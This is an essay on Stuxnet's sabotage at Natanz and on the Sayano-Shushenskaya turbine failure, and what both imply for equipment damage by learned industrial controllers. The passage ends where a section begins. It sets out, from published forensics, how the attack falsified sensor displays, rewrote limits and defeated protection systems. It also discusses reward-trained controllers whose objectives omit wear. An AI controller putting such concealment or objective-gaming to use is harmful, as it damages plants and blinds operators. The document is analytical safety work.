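# What Stuxnet shows about equipment damage by learned industrial controllers

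## How plant control, limits and equipment damage fit together

Stuxnet was malicious software built to damage the gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It took over industrial controllers and made them run the centrifuges in ways that strain the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside. The antivirus company VirusBlokAda discovered it in 2010, although someone had sent an earlier variant to a virus-scanning site in 2007. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed how it worked from the attack code and evidence about the plant's design. He cautions that nobody outside knows how many controllers it infected, so there is better evidence of what the attackers intended than of how much damage they did.

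Some plants now use learned controllers, which get their rule for choosing actions from data or simulator training instead of from an engineer. Some features of Stuxnet's sabotage could recur in these plants, either because someone tampered with the controller or because its designers left equipment wear out of the quantity they trained it to maximize. Four of these features matter most, though Stuxnet's two attacks, an earlier one on gas pressure and a later one on rotor speed, did not share all four.

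- **Slow damage.** Langner concludes that the pressure attack was more likely meant to make rotors break early than to wreck them on the spot. A mass failure would have been easy for Iranian engineers to trace.
- **Permitted commands.** The manipulation ran through the plant's own controllers, and the equipment beneath them treated their orders as valid.
- **Timing to operating states.** The pressure attack began only when the process reached a specific combination of conditions.
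- **Falsified observations.** During the pressure attack, the code replayed 21 seconds of recorded sensor values in a loop, so that screens and alarm software showed normal operation. The speed attack did not use this replay.

A learned controller might also differ from Stuxnet in how damage arises and how far it spreads. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of valves, pressures and rotors, but an optimizer searching for a higher score may find a damaging way to run the plant without anyone designing it. A learned controller may also control more of the plant than the controllers it replaces, so one fault could affect more equipment. Both differences are hypotheses, and both depend on how a plant divides control, display and protection among separate pieces of equipment.

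### The control loop

A pump may have to empty a tank that water flows into at a varying rate. In the simplest arrangement, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Improving Pumping System Performance* (2006) illustrates, the tank contains two switches. The pump starts when the water reaches the high switch and stops when it falls to the low one.

A finer arrangement has a sensor that measures the level continuously and a drive that can vary the pump's speed. The controller holds a target level, the setpoint, and keeps comparing the measurement with it. If the water stands above the setpoint, the pump speeds up. The standard recipe is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the correction *u* from the error *e*, the gap between measured level and setpoint:

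u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The three terms respond to the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the constants Kp, Ki and Kd for the particular tank and pump.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the general pattern of a control loop. A sensor sends measurements to a controller, the controller computes a command from them and the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve, switch or motor changes the process. Loops can also be stacked, with an upper loop supplying the setpoint for a lower one. In a waterworks, a supervisory program might choose the tank level for the next hour while a lower loop adjusts the pump to hold it.

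In many plants the lower loop runs in a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators. It has no screen or keyboard, so operators watch the process and change setpoints at a separate display. That display often gets its numbers from the PLC's memory rather than directly from the pump, so an incorrect value in memory appears on the display as if it were a measurement.

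Unlike this routine control, protection systems act only when a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. On the tank, a second level switch with its own wiring might shut the inlet before the water overflows. NIST notes that such systems are often independent of ordinary control, so that a failure in one does not disable the other, though some modern designs combine the two. Software can still compromise an independent protection system. Stuxnet's pressure attack took over the PLCs that ran the protection system at Natanz.

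### Three boundaries

When people say that a controller stays "within the envelope", they may mean within what a device accepts, what the operating limits allow, or what the equipment can withstand over its life.

A device accepts a command if it is well formed and within the configured range, which can be a loose test. Stuxnet's speed attack commanded centrifuges that normally turn at 63,000 revolutions per minute to speed up to 84,600, and it relied on the frequency converters, the power supplies that set motor speed, to carry out the command. Langner thinks the same converters would probably have refused to brake the rotors abruptly. The converters therefore did have limits, but those limits allowed speeds well above the plant's intended operating speed.

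Operating limits are narrower. The tank's limits are a minimum and a maximum level. The pump's limits include a minimum and a maximum flow, and pump engineers call the range between them the allowable operating region.

Equipment life sets a further limit, but a gradual one. Every centrifugal pump has a best efficiency point, the flow at which it wastes the least energy and, in most designs, puts the least sideways load on its bearings. The preferred operating region is the range of flows around that point where vibration and hydraulic forces do not significantly shorten the pump's service life. A pump running outside this region but inside the wider allowable region stays within its flow limits but may wear faster. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the operating life of the roller and ball bearings in most such pumps varies inversely with the cube of the load. A 26 percent higher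 load therefore halves bearing life, because 1.26³ is about 2, and doubling the load reduces it to an eighth.

Starting and stopping shows the gap between the boundaries more plainly. Suppose water enters the tank at a steady rate *q*, the pump removes it at a rate *Q*, and a volume *V* lies between the low and high switches. The tank takes V/q to fill and V/(Q − q) to drain, so the time from one start to the next is

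T = V/q + V/(Q − q)

If the inflow is 30 cubic meters an hour, the pump moves 60, and the volume between its start and stop levels is 10 cubic meters, each cycle lasts 40 minutes and the pump starts 36 times a day. If a controller holds the level ten times more tightly, with 1 cubic meter between start and stop, the cycle shrinks to 4 minutes and the pump starts 360 times a day.

Each of those starts is a valid command, and the water level stays within its limits and looks steadier on the operator's screen than before. But each start wears the pump. Most motors draw five to six times their normal current as they start, and high-voltage contacts can spark each time they open or close. The seal around the shaft needs a turn or two before its lubricating film forms, so it wears a little at every start, and bearings under cyclical loading tend to fail sooner than bearings in constant use. It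 is hard to say how much sooner this pump would fail. Some pumps are made for frequent starting, and a variable-speed drive can cut the starting current to about 1.5 times normal. But neither the drive's acceptance of the command nor the limits on water level would reveal the wear.

An owner who understands a kind of wear can set an operating limit for it, such as a maximum number of starts per hour. The difficulty is with wear that no written limit covers.

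### Learned controllers

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a controller by trial and error. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a case on real equipment: the heating network of a research factory, with two gas-fired units that make both heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store. Every three minutes the controller receives an observation, which includes storage temperatures, heat demand, energy prices and which machines are on. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, then selects one of three settings for each of the four components, 81 combinations in all. A reward follows, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time,

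r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. That sum is the controller's objective.

Trial and error on a working plant would be slow and risky, so the controller was trained in a simulator. The team calibrated the simulator until its two-day totals came within 6 percent of the measured value for electricity and 5 percent for gas. On the real network, the controller ran stably but performed significantly worse than it had in simulation. A simulator can also differ from the plant by leaving out wear. If the simulated machines never age and the reward has no term for switching, nothing in training discourages the controller from switching them whenever that increases its reward.

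All three boundaries appear in this network. The learned controller sends its choices through an interface on the PLC, whose own programs still sequence the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves a set range (45 to 85 °C during production), the old rule-based control takes over until the temperature recovers. This fallback responds only to temperature, so it would not stop a policy from switching the gas-fired units on and off every few minutes. Frequent switching ages the units, and their manufacturer specifies that they should run for at least three hours at a time on average. To limit this wear, Lademann and colleagues added penalties for switch-ons and short runs to the reward, and blocked any action that would stop a unit before it had run for three hours. They point out that wear has no direct price, so someone has to decide how heavily it counts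 against gas and electricity. They used the existing rule-based strategy as a reference for the weights.

Some learned controllers act on machinery only through a conventional controller. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) tests, on a simulated industrial process, a design in which the learned part finds good operating parameters and an ordinary PID loop carries them out. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) covers uses from scheduling the setpoints of chemical reactors to regulating tanks directly, and finds a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry. Whether a learned controller has wide authority therefore has to be established for each plant. A controller limited to setpoints can still cause wear, because a level setpoint that jumps up and down every few minutes can wear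 out a pump just as repeated start and stop commands can.

A learned controller can come to damage equipment by two routes. A misspecified controller does what its objective rewards, and the objective omits something the owner cares about. For the tank, an engineer might write the reward for each time step as

r = −(cost of electricity used) − w·(level − setpoint)²

where *w* sets how much a deviation in level matters. Nothing in that expression counts starts. If the electricity price moves every few minutes, a policy that starts the pump at each dip may score very well, and nobody will have intended the worn seals.

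A controller is compromised when an adversary has altered its policy, training or observations. For example, an adversary who shifts the level readings could make a sound policy cycle the pump. An adversary can also choose when to act and try to hide the effects.

The two cases call for different checks. Comparing the installed policy with the approved copy can reveal that someone replaced the policy after approval, but it can't detect a misspecified controller, because the approved copy is itself faulty. No one is falsifying the sensors of a misspecified controller, so the start counter and vibration readings should still be accurate for anyone who checks them. An intruder who deletes the wear penalty before training also produces a compromised controller, but it may behave exactly like a misspecified one, and only a record of who changed the reward would distinguish the two.

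### Stuxnet in arguments about AI

Langner wrote in 2013 that Stuxnet's tactics were generic, and that the method of engineering such attacks could be taught in school and ultimately put into algorithms. Writers on AI risk have since discussed Stuxnet, mostly in the context of deliberate attacks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists it as a historical precedent for cyberattacks that use AI, but notes that it probably did not involve modern AI.

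In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. They discuss Stuxnet when explaining how AI can affect intervention. They say Stuxnet was not known to have been developed with AI, but use it to show that software can directly control the part of a physical system that acts on the world. They then give an example of AI-assisted attacks, a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code.

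That is a modest use of the case, and the forensic record supports it. The 21-second replay would have fitted equally well under their sensing heading, since it cut off operators and alarms from the real state of the process. Chin and colleagues treat goals that diverge from what people intended in a different part of the paper, with examples such as an Air Canada chatbot that promised a discount against company policy. A learned controller whose reward omits wear belongs both in that part and in the one that covers Stuxnet, because its goal is wrong and its output moves machinery. Because people chose Stuxnet's damaging steps, the case is evidence only about the machinery and cannot show whether a trained policy would find such steps unaided.

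## What the forensic record shows about Stuxnet's sabotage

Most of what outsiders know about Stuxnet comes from its code. Langner's consultancy analyzed the code, and Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) did the same for the security company Symantec in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) compared the speeds in the code with what their Washington institute knew about Iranian centrifuges. They also used reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz.

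Outsiders saw much less of the plant itself. An official close to the IAEA said Iran never let inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers.

### A plant that expected breakage

The centrifuges at Natanz enriched uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas at very low pressure, inside thin metal rotors. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an old European design that Langner says Iran never managed to run reliably. The plant linked 164 centrifuges into a cascade of 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10, and enriched gas left at one end and depleted gas at the other.

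Iran's centrifuges already broke in normal operation, so a few more broken rotors would not have looked like an attack. Iran could make centrifuges faster than they broke, but it needed a way to keep a cascade running while broken ones were replaced. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the protection system isolated it by shutting its valves, and staff replaced it while the others kept spinning. An official press photograph from 2008 shows a control-room screen with grey dots for two isolated centrifuges. Isolating several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure in the rest, so Iran gave every stage an exhaust valve that vented the excess gas when the pressure passed a setpoint.

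### The pressure attack

The earlier attack ran on the large Siemens PLCs that controlled this protection system. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analyzed the oldest known version for Symantec in *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013) and found that the code closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked. It left the valves open on the 24 feed-stage centrifuges and closed them on every centrifuge at the two ends of the cascade. Gas kept flowing in and had little or no way out, so the pressure rose in the centrifuges that were still connected.

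The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013) estimates how higher gas pressure would affect a rotor. The gas at the rotor wall is normally at perhaps 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760), and it turns solid at about 130 torr. An uneven solid layer would unbalance the rotor, which could then wobble until it damaged its bearings or struck the casing. The extra mass on the wall could also make the rotor fail. Langner notes that higher pressure puts more mechanical stress on the rotor even before the gas solidifies.

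The attack could begin only after the process had settled, which McDonald and colleagues estimate might take about 30 days. Each cascade had to be either shut down or running for at least three days. Either one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or the combined running time of all the cascades had to exceed 297 days. Most pressure readings had to be within an expected range, and between three and seven of 21 auxiliary valves had to have opened in the previous two days.

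These conditions probably helped Stuxnet hide the attack as well as damage the equipment, because a 21-second loop of recorded readings looks normal only if the process hardly changes from one minute to the next.

The attack phase ended when the pressure near the feed stage passed five times its expected value, or after a time limit of about two hours. The code then opened most of the auxiliary valves, which may have emptied the cascade into a dump tank. It continued the false readings for several more minutes, then reset itself and returned to waiting. In Langner's somewhat different account, the code ended the attack based on the state of the centrifuges, most likely measured by their vibration sensors.

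### The speed attack

In 2009 the attackers turned to the smaller Siemens PLCs that set rotor speeds through frequency converters. Langner (2013) describes this as a move from complex and stealthy to simple and crude. The code ordered a speed of 84,600 revolutions per minute and ended this overspeed phase after 15 minutes. About a month later it ordered the rotors down to 120 revolutions per minute and back up again, which took 50 minutes in all. The two sequences then alternated.

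Slowing an IR-1 centrifuge can damage it because it runs above several critical speeds, at which its rotor resonates and shakes. The rotor crosses these speeds whenever it starts or stops, and it can break at each crossing. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, add that a rotor can also lose its balance if it slows with gas still inside.

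The speed attack's trigger depended mostly on elapsed time. Falliere and colleagues found that the code counted reports from converters running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, where one hertz is one rotor turn per second. At the expected rate of reports, the count took about 13 days before the first attack and about 27 days before each later one, and was followed by a two-hour wait. Counting only reports in this range confirmed that the centrifuges were up to speed, but the code did not check whether the process was especially vulnerable at that moment. Unlike the pressure attack, the speed attack was therefore barely timed to the state of the plant.

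The rotors may never have reached the speeds that the code ordered. Albright and colleagues calculated that the acceleration rate in the code, 0.3525 hertz per second, would add about 317 hertz over 15 minutes. Iran often ran its centrifuges at 1,007 hertz to reduce breakage, and from there a rotor would have reached 1,324 hertz, or about 79,400 revolutions per minute. From the nominal 1,064 hertz, it would have reached about 82,900 revolutions per minute. Either speed might still have broken the rotor by setting off another resonance.

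Albright and colleagues think the rotors could have slowed by less than 200 hertz, or 12,000 revolutions per minute, during the 50 minutes. In that case they never came near a stop, and they may have crossed few of the critical speeds that Langner's explanation depends on.

### Was the damage meant to be slow?

At the end of 2010, Langner wrote that the attack was meant to proceed "slowly and incrementally". His later report explains why. In the pressure attack, the code monitored the pressure closely and stopped before the gas solidified. Letting it solidify would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller and revealed the sabotage.

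The attackers already had code that could have disabled the protection system, but in the speed attack they left it working, so it could still isolate cracked rotors. They also scheduled a second speed sequence a month after the first, which makes sense only if they expected many centrifuges to survive.

Langner also sees a strategic motive for damaging the centrifuges gradually. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed the program by two years, and that destroying all the working centrifuges at once would have delayed it no longer than that. A long run of unexplained failures would also have made Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

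Calculations from the Institute for Science and International Security fit this account less well. Five times a wall pressure of 20 to 30 torr is 100 to 150 torr, a range that includes the point where the gas solidifies, so an attack that stops there has at most a narrow margin against sudden destruction. The institute estimates that the pressure attack could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade (about 18 percent) or, in a worse case, all 54 that stayed connected (a third). It believes that the speed attack destroyed most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit. McDonald and colleagues took the switch to rotor speed as a sign that the pressure attack had not fully met the attackers' goals.

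Langner's and the institute's accounts are both compatible with slow damage to the plant as a whole, since the attacks came about a month apart and reached only some of the cascades. If Langner is right, the pressure attack strained rotors that might break weeks later in normal running, whereas on the institute's account many would have broken during the attack. Only Langner's account resembles the gradual wear that a learned controller might cause, and it rests on an inference about what the attackers wanted.

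### Orders that the equipment accepted

The equipment accepted the harmful commands in both attacks. This is unsurprising in the pressure attack, because the protection system routinely closed isolation valves. The danger came from closing 110 valve sets together while gas kept flowing in, and from keeping them closed, rather than from any single closure. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, operators normally reopen such valves within a few minutes. The institute suspects that gas trapped for longer heats up and can block the small scoops that draw it out of the centrifuge.

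In the speed attack, the converters accepted a command for a speed about a third above normal. Stress in the wall of a spinning rotor grows with the square of its speed, so this would raise the stress by about 80 percent. Albright and colleagues calculate that the rotor wall would move at 443 meters per second at 1,410 hertz. They estimate that the aluminum rotor can withstand at most about 440 to 450 meters per second.

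Stuxnet therefore stayed "within the envelope" only in the sense that the devices accepted its commands. McDonald and colleagues write that the worm made machines run outside their "safe or normal performance envelope", which fairly describes the rotors.

Falliere and colleagues found that the PLC could change the converters' maximum frequency setting over the plant network, which makes the converters' acceptance of Stuxnet's commands even less reassuring. Stuxnet raised the maximum to 1,410 hertz and ordered the converters to run at 100 percent of it. To slow the rotors, it lowered the maximum to 2 hertz and sent the same order. Albright and Stricker report that the attack also shut off the warnings and safety controls in the system that ran the converters.

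A limit of this kind does not protect against a controller that can rewrite it. When engineers describe the actuation authority of a controller, learned or not, they need to include the settings it can change as well as the motors and valves it can move.

### What the screens showed

Stuxnet replayed recorded normal sensor values only in its pressure attack. The plant's own program kept running on those values while Stuxnet's code discarded the program's commands. Many accounts say that Stuxnet showed operators the recording while it drove the rotors too fast. Langner, whose group uncovered the recording in 2010, calls that the most common technical misconception about the case.

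In the speed attack, the code suspended the plant's program instead. The speeds in the PLC's memory then stopped updating, so a display that read from that memory would have kept showing the last normal values.

Falliere and colleagues give a different account of the speed attack, in which Stuxnet recorded the earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC, Siemens's monitoring software, through functions it had altered on the Windows computer. The two analyses disagree about whether the displayed speeds were out of date or falsified. They agree that the screen would have looked normal and that the plant's program was halted rather than working from false inputs. It is unclear whether anyone at Natanz had such a screen, since Langner found no WinCC display in the control-room footage he studied.

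Stale values could hide the changes in rotor speed because the speed barely varies in normal operation, but there were other signs. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slowing down and speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall. An engineer with a reason to check the PLC could also have used ordinary diagnostic tools to see that its program had stopped for up to an hour.

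### Sound controllers with false inputs

The exhaust valves should have defeated the pressure attack by venting the excess gas. A small pressure controller in each stage, rather than the main PLC, directly controlled the valves. The attackers had to keep 15 of these valves shut in every cascade. Langner assumes, "with some uncertainty left", that they did so by changing how the controllers interpreted sensor readings.

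A pressure sensor turns pressure into an electrical signal, and because it does so imperfectly, the controller corrects the signal with a calibration curve. If *v* is the signal, *c* the curve and *s* the setpoint, the controller's rule is:

open the exhaust valve when c(v) > s

According to Langner, the code replaced the curve with one that converted every signal into a normal pressure reading. It left the rule and the setpoint as Iran's engineers had set them. The controller compared the false reading with its setpoint and kept the valve shut, which was correct for that reading, while the real pressure climbed. Six more sensors, mostly at the cascade's inlet and outlets, needed the same change because their readings would otherwise have triggered an alarm and closed the feed valves when the flow was blocked.

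The evidence for this is indirect. Langner inferred from the attack code that each cascade had 21 pressure controllers, and he identified their make from plant footage. That model has no built-in connection to the plant network, so he supposes that an adapter linked it to the PLC. McDonald and colleagues divide the attack into eight steps, none of which includes a recalibration. Langner's idea explains why the exhaust valves would have stayed shut, but nobody has confirmed it.

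If he is right, these pressure controllers are the closest precedent in Stuxnet for a sound controller that does harm because its inputs are false. The plant's main program is a weaker precedent because, although it also received false values, its commands no longer reached the valves, so its mistakes had no effect. A learned controller with a sound policy and altered sensor values would resemble the pressure controllers, because the plant would still carry out its commands. But it would usually have many inputs, while each pressure controller had only one, so an attacker would have to keep the false values consistent with each other.

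### Reach and plant knowledge

A smaller PLC controlled the 164 drives of a single cascade, while a larger one controlled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, a third of the 2,952 in a full section of the plant. The speed attack could reach as many centrifuges by coordinating the smaller PLCs. Falliere and colleagues found that when one smaller PLC finished its waiting period, software on the Windows computer started the attack on the others connected to that computer at almost the same time.

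The attackers gained control of hundreds of machines without adding any equipment. Iran already ran those machines through a few controllers, so whoever controlled the code on them could control the machines.

Using that authority required detailed knowledge of the plant. McDonald and colleagues found a table in the pressure code listing the maximum expected number of centrifuges in each stage, from two at one end to 24 at the feed. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested their work on a functioning IR-1 cascade with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond differently. Falliere and colleagues guess that five to ten core developers worked for about six months, in addition to testers and managers. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

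So much detail also made the pressure attack fragile. Langner thinks the slightest oversight, or any change in the plant's configuration, could have left the attack with no effect or, at worst, crashed the program, which Iranian engineers would have noticed quickly. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and either change would have made the attack useless.

The speed attack depended on fewer details, but it also required a plant with particular equipment. The code checked for at least 33 frequency converters from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the main plant at Natanz used either make. Iran had also bought converters from German and Turkish companies, and a cascade with too few converters of the expected makes would not have triggered the attack.

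### How much damage Stuxnet did

For some years, analysts disagreed about whether the pressure attack had been usable. Symantec's 2011 dossier, which dealt with the later versions of Stuxnet, described the pressure code as unfinished and said it was disabled because a function was missing. Langner (2011) found it implausible that the attackers had disabled it on purpose, but he did not claim that it had run at Natanz, writing, "We just don't know." He added that it might be equally hard to tell whether the objects on the inspectors' cameras were damaged centrifuges.

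Two years later Symantec found the complete code in the older version. By then Langner agreed that the later version contained the pressure attack but did not execute it. These findings established what the code could do, but not whether it had ever damaged a rotor.

The best-known figure for the damage, from Albright and colleagues, is that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. By February 2010 it had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, called A26. The timing suggests a link to Stuxnet, since Falliere and colleagues traced the later version's first known infections, in June 2009, to organizations with a presence in Iran.

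But IR-1 centrifuges often broke in ordinary use. Officials close to the IAEA put ordinary failures at up to 10 percent a year, which would be almost 900 a year if that rate applied to all 8,692 centrifuges installed by November 2009. Losing 1,000 in a few months is well above that rate, though a batch of badly made parts could also explain it. Albright and colleagues found this explanation unsatisfactory because it does not explain why the centrifuges in A26 ran for so long before they failed. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation.

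There is even less evidence about the pressure attack. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that up to 20 percent of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's first phase of operation. This is close to the institute's estimate of 18 percent for the attack, but the institute acknowledges that poor operation could also have caused the crashes.

Barzashka is more skeptical. Her *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) calls the evidence of impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. The production figures partly support her. Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. In a 2011 update quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, Albright's institute credited Stuxnet with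 delaying the centrifuge program in 2010, but not the buildup of enriched uranium. It added that centrifuges might be harder to destroy by cyberattack than often believed.

Iran had thousands of spares, so its stockpile could have grown even if many rotors broke. It replaced 1,000 centrifuges, but that does not prove that Stuxnet broke them. Knowing how many controllers were infected would narrow the range of estimates considerably, but that number is still unknown. Some of the uncertainty probably results from the attackers' method. If they set out to make sabotage look like the usual unreliability of a bad machine, failure counts alone could not distinguish the two.

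### Whether others could copy it

In July 2026, WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) described Stuxnet as a blueprint that bad actors could follow. Langner similarly claims that its tactics are generic, though he accepts that the code fitted only one plant. He means the method of finding a physical weakness in the process and then the controllers that can reach it.

He does not think that an attack on civilian infrastructure would need the resources of a state. On the controllers, Stuxnet used legitimate product features rather than programming errors, so a vendor could not quickly fix the weakness. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, often in nearly identical configurations, so what attackers learn about one plant helps them attack others. Attackers who did not mind being discovered could also skip the costly disguise.

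Falliere and colleagues were more cautious. They stressed how complex Stuxnet was and how much it took to develop, and they left open whether it would begin a new generation of attacks or remain a once-in-a-decade event. Langner conceded in 2013 that he could not explain why America's adversaries had not tried something similar.

His evidence that the pressure attack was brittle also limits his claim. If changing the number of stages was enough to defeat it, an attacker who borrowed its tactics would still have to learn the new plant in detail, at least for an attack that delicate. A cruder attack would require less knowledge, but engineers would find the damage sooner.

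Later discoveries show that Stuxnet was not the only malware to use false numbers to make competent people or sound equipment do damage. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) describes a program that silently altered the results of high-precision calculations and physical simulations, which could lead to anything from wrong research findings to wrecked equipment. According to SecurityWeek, the security company SentinelOne found that attackers had used it in 2005, two years before the first known sample of Stuxnet. Fast16 targeted engineers' calculations rather than their PLCs, so its code has little in common with Stuxnet's.

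*Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (YAC News, 2026) describes a more recent case. It covers a November 30, 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers had tampered with the safety logic in industrial controllers and weakened their alarms. The pressure attack at Natanz also interfered with protective functions, but this similarity does not show that CyberAv3ngers copied Stuxnet or could match its makers' knowledge of a process.

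## A turbine destroyed in automatic operation without an attacker

On August 17, 2009, a turbine at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Siberia tore loose from its mounting. Water flooded the machine hall, and 75 people died. Nobody had attacked the plant. Nikolai Kutin, head of Rostekhnadzor, Russia's industrial safety agency, said inspecting the turbine was enough to rule out terrorism, according to Interfax's *Watchdog says broken turbine blade, generator gyration not causes of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP* (2009).

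The turbine, Unit 2, had run overnight under automatic control, raising and lowering its output to match demand on the grid. Many of the bolts holding down its cover had fatigue cracks, which grow gradually under repeated loading. An ordinary controller had issued damaging commands during normal operation, though engineers still disagree about how much of the destruction those commands explain.

### The rough zone

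The plant had ten Francis turbines, each driving a 640-megawatt generator. In a Francis turbine, water comes down a large pipe called the penstock, passes through a ring of adjustable vanes and turns a bladed wheel called the runner. It then leaves downward through the draft tube. The controller changes the power output by turning the vanes.

At part load, the water still swirls as it leaves the runner, and the swirl can form a rope-like vortex in the draft tube. Fedorov and Petrenya (2021), in *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС*, describe how this vortex can become unstable and circle the center of the tube. The resulting pressure pulses, a few each second, shake the whole machine. Kurzin and Seleznev (2010), in *Mechanism of emergence of intense vibrations of turbines on the Sayano-Shushensk hydro power plant*, found that the water in the turbine's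 passages also has natural oscillations, which strengthen the vibration.

Engineers call the range of output where this happens the rough zone. Don Erpenbeck, a specialist in large hydroelectric machines, says crossing it "feels like an earthquake" in the powerhouse. Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022) summarizes his talk on the accident.

Engineers tested the full-size turbines in the late 1980s and divided their output into four zones. *Analytical-numerical analysis of closed-form dynamic model of Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant* (Kuznetsov, Yuldashev and Yuldashev, 2021) describes these zones. The zone boundaries shift with the head, the height through which the water falls. Frank Hamill, an engineer at the construction company Bechtel, gave the boundaries for Unit 2 in a 2010 article in Water Power Magazine.

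| Zone | Output of Unit 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 265 MW | Allowed, but inefficient |
| II (the rough zone) | 265 to 570 MW | Not recommended |
| III | 570 to 640 MW | Recommended |
| IV | Above 640 MW | Forbidden |

Zone IV was forbidden because field tests had shown pulses in the draft tube resonating with the penstock. Zone II could hardly be forbidden in the same way, because it lies between the two zones where the turbine was meant to run, and a unit cannot go from 200 megawatts to 600 without crossing it. Fedorov and Petrenya call Zone II a transitional zone, not recommended for prolonged operation.

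That left open how often a unit could cross the zone and how long it could stay there. The manufacturer had set no limits or instructions for zone II, according to *Reflections on Russian Accident on August 17th 2009* (Kolesnikov, 2009), a presentation for insurance engineers based largely on the official report. A controller could therefore send a unit through the zone any number of times without breaking a rule. Erpenbeck's practice is to cross a rough zone as fast as possible and not too often.

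### Unit 2's last night

Sayano-Shushenskaya normally ran at a steady output because of its wide rough zones, according to Hamill. Another plant, at Bratsk, usually adjusted its output to meet most of the changes in the grid's demand. JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the official findings, puts Bratsk's usual share of this work at 80 percent and Sayano-Shushenskaya's at 20. On the evening of August 16, a fire at Bratsk cut its control link, and the grid operator gave all of this work to Sayano-Shushenskaya. About 70 percent of the regional load came from aluminum smelters, whose demand can change abruptly.

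The plant's joint load controller, which divided the required output among the units, had entered regular service only that summer. Staff considered Unit 2 the most reliable because it had just been repaired and had a new speed governor, the device that moves the vanes. They therefore made it the lead unit, the first to respond when the required output changed.

Unit 2 became the lead unit at 11:14 p.m. Its load changed 12 times between midnight and 2:30 a.m., and the plant's total output ranged from 2,800 to 4,415 megawatts over the night. At 8:00 a.m. Unit 2 was producing 605 megawatts. By 8:13 its output had fallen to 475 megawatts, well inside the rough zone, and 25 seconds later it had dropped to zero.

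Accounts differ on how often Unit 2 crossed the rough zone, partly because they count over different periods:

- Fedorov and Petrenya count five complete crossings from 11:14 p.m. onward, with the failure during the sixth. Hamill's "some six" crossings in the hours before the accident fits this.
- Erpenbeck counts four crossings within a single hour of that night, two up and two down.
- Kolesnikov counts 232 entries into the zone during 2009, lasting 46 minutes in all.

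Kolesnikov's figures imply about 12 seconds per entry into the rough zone, which is close to the time needed to cross it directly. The zone was 305 megawatts wide, and the joint controller could reportedly change a unit's load by 30 megawatts a second. Unit 2 therefore seems to have passed through quickly. Erpenbeck describes hours in the rough zone over a few days, which is hard to reconcile with 46 minutes in the whole year.

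Unit 4 entered the zone 490 times in 2009, more than twice as often as Unit 2, but its cover stayed on. The number of crossings alone cannot explain Unit 2's failure, so that unit's condition must also have mattered.

The vibration of Unit 2's bearing reached 840 micrometers at the time of the accident, against a limit of 160. Thirteen minutes earlier, according to Kolesnikov, it was already 3.75 times the limit, or 600 micrometers. By Hamill's timeline, the unit was producing 605 megawatts at that point, which is in the recommended zone. If both accounts are right, the unit was vibrating dangerously even where it was supposed to run smoothly. Hamill notes that nobody had rebalanced the runner after welders repaired it earlier that year.

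Erpenbeck adds that the unit spent much of the night below 250 megawatts. That was allowed, but he considers it hard on the machine because small vortices form between the runner blades.

### What broke

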